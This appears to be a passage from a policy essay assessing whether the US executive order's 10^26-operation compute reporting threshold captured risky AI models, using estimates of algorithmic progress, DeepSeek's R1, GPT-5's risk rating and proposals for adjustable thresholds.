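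The values of k for the three Llama generations range from 0.12 to 0.20, but using either extreme barely changes the figure of 2.0. A more serious weakness is that a general score does not measure skill at making weapons or breaking into computers, and it can hide specialization. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, which could matter for cyberattacks.

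Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already argued that small models were overtaking large ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Comparing parameters slightly overstates her point, because the order counted operations, not parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. Both were also far below 10^26. Her better evidence is a trend on a public leaderboard, where the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years.

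Her argument about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting particular abilities, some of which improve erratically. No one could have worked out from such evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26. Heim and Koessler largely accept this uncertainty and treat it as a reason for officials to ask questions about the largest models. This is a reasonable argument for having a threshold, but not much of a reason to prefer 10^26 to 10^25.

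### What a developer knows before training

The best-supported premise is that developers know their compute in advance. A company planning to spend $140 million on a training run will have calculated how many operations it needs. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can also check the total without seeing the model or its data.

Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) urged BIS to use performance thresholds instead of compute thresholds, because a model trained with less compute but performing better could be far riskier. The center, part of a Washington think tank, noted that draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute assessed risk by capability. Performance is closer to what officials cared about, but BIS wanted notice of training runs up to six months ahead, when there would be no model to test.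 Even after training, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company can pick tests its model will fail.

Despite these objections, reporting rules could use both compute and capability tests. A developer could report planned training runs above a compute threshold, then report any finished model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, whatever its size.

Training compute, which a developer knows in advance, has also become a less complete measure of what makes a model capable. Reasoning models, for example, use extra computation while answering. If a developer runs a finished model for ten times as long on each question, its answers may improve a good deal while its training compute stays the same.

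In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. That is worse advice now that developers use much more compute for post-training. They did account for later improvements, citing estimates that these could raise performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

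They suggested that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements. If officials worried about what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do with 2023 methods, that margin would have lowered the threshold to 10^25, the figure the European Union chose. But Heim and Koessler thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

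### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, soon provided a counterexample with its V3 model, released in December 2024. The company reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about a thirtieth of the compute set by the general threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which it released on 20 January 2025, the day Trump rescinded the order. For R1 to reach 10^26 operations, the reinforcement learning would have had to use 29 times as much compute as V3's pretraining, and there is no sign that it used nearly that much.

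OpenAI probably used about a hundred times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek used to train R1. The developers reported that R1 answered 71.5% of the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark and GPT-4.5 answered 71.4%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, they reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 36.7% for GPT-4.5.

This comparison favors R1, because both tests reward step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. But such reasoning is also useful to someone planning an attack, so a regulator could not dismiss the result.

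R1 also came after OpenAI's o1, which had shown that this kind of training worked. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development spending on compute went to the final training of released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. A company that learns from the leaders can skip some of that other work, but it is unclear how much, because final training took 22.6% of such spending at MiniMax and only 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies that followed the leaders.

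A compute threshold can still give early warning if models trained with less compute usually follow those trained with more. Officials would hear about a dangerous ability when a large developer first reached it, and would have some time before smaller developers caught up. But o1 was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the threshold would have missed both o1 and the model that copied it.

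DeepSeek is Chinese, so it probably would not have had to report R1. But even an American company that trained the same model in the same way would not have had to report it under the general threshold.

### How far the threshold drifted

Researchers describe the falling compute cost of a given ability as algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 takes much less three years later:

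10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

The most widely cited estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is roughly threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives it as 2.83 times a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues put the rate at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It found a rate of 16 or 60, depending on how the levels were combined.

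| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed by October 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI converts it | 2.23 times | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| The 2024 study, rounded | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 |
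| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The bottom of the table is not believable, because a rate of 60 times a year would mean that a developer could now match a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 with less than a six-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The rate may describe how quickly followers caught up over two years, but it can't safely be extended to three years at any scale. MIRI itself expected a rate of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

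A direct comparison supports a rate closer to the top of the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies progress by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

Small developers may gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in experiments that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If improvements help most at large scales, some of the measured progress comes from larger training runs and is not available to someone training a small model. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

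Even so, at the slowest rate in the table, matching the capability that 10^26 operations represented in October 2023 would take less than a tenth of that compute three years later. The size of this change is very uncertain, but its direction clearly allowed capable models to fall below the threshold.

### Models their own developers called high-risk

General benchmarks only indirectly measure whether a model is the kind the order was aimed at. Some developers classify their own models by how much the models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which is much closer to the order's definition.

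When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this and was taking a precaution. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the order's threshold. GPT-5 is therefore the best candidate for a model that the threshold would have missed even though its developer placed it in a high-risk category.

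It is uncertain whether GPT-5 crossed the threshold. The threshold is only about 1.7 times the estimate of its training compute, and that estimate comes without a stated method. The finding that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 doesn't settle this, because a model could use half as much as GPT-4.5 and still be above 10^26.

If the estimate is right, though, the threshold would have required OpenAI to report GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though OpenAI considered GPT-5 the more worrying of these two 2025 models. It had rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk under an earlier version of its scale.

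Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the estimate of its training compute is too uncertain to show whether the model was above or below the threshold, so it doesn't help to decide whether training compute picked out the models the order was aimed at.

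Most of the closed models released in 2026 have no usable estimate of training compute. The test can't be completed because it is unknown whether the ones rated high for biology or cyberattack were trained with more or less than 10^26 operations. The ratings also depend on each company's judgment and caution, so they are an imperfect standard even where the compute is known.

### Leaving everyone else alone

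The threshold exempted smaller developers. Hooker thought it exempted too many, since no model in use exceeded it when she wrote, and warned that a threshold set too high risks becoming "decorative". She pointed out that models trained with far less than 10^26 operations already produce toxic text and leak personal information from their training data.

Heim and Koessler would deal with these harms through rules that apply to models of any size or to particular uses, such as hiring. This seems right, because the reporting duty was meant for severe security risks and other parts of the order covered privacy and civil rights.

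Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the same objection as Divyansh Kaushik, that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute. This is true but probably didn't matter much at 10^26, where halving the compute for a run would save about $70 million. Avoiding a few hundred hours of paperwork would have added little to that incentive, unless a developer was very worried about its trade secrets. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the order ended, so the threshold can't explain its smaller size.

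### What happens without updates

Officials never updated the 10^26 threshold, so over time it would have covered more large models while missing more of the capable smaller ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, in its median case, that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. The government would have received more reports each year, but fewer of the reported models, as a share, would have been the kind it was worried about.

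Updating the threshold can't fix both problems at once. In October 2023, it was about five times GPT-4's training compute. To stay five times above the largest known model, Grok 4, it would have had to rise to about 2.5 × 10^27 by October 2026. Keeping it at the same level of capability would have meant lowering it to 3.7 × 10^24, nearly 700 times less than that, even at the modest rate of threefold progress a year.

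In 2023, a single compute threshold could plausibly identify both the next generation of models and the first models with dangerous abilities. By 2026, officials would have had to choose which of the two the threshold should identify.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank models each year on several measures of risk and examine the top 5 to 10%, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would keep the number of models under review manageable, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would rank high enough to be examined.

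Heim and Koessler mention another option, setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25, which would just have included GPT-5 but would still have been about fifteen times too high to include a model like DeepSeek's R1.

Defenders of a fixed figure can reply that 10^26 still separates large developers from small ones, and MiniMax's figures support this. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that the company spent about $32 million on the final training of all the models it released in 2025. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that buys about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, so all the models combined would have been well below the threshold.

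The separation should also last for some years. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $140 million training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million after three years and $5 million after ten.

This reply defends the threshold well as a way to find companies. OpenAI would have had to notify BIS about GPT-4.5, and under the proposed rule BIS could probably have asked about smaller models such as GPT-5 in its follow-up questions. But the order's threshold applied to models, and a company that reported one model had no clear duty to report a more dangerous one below 10^26. The threshold would also have missed a smaller company that reached the same abilities with less compute.

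If the aim is only to find large companies, a revenue test like the one in California's law would identify many of the same ones without anyone having to count operations. But it would have missed xAI in 2024, when the company had 100,000 H100s and very little revenue.
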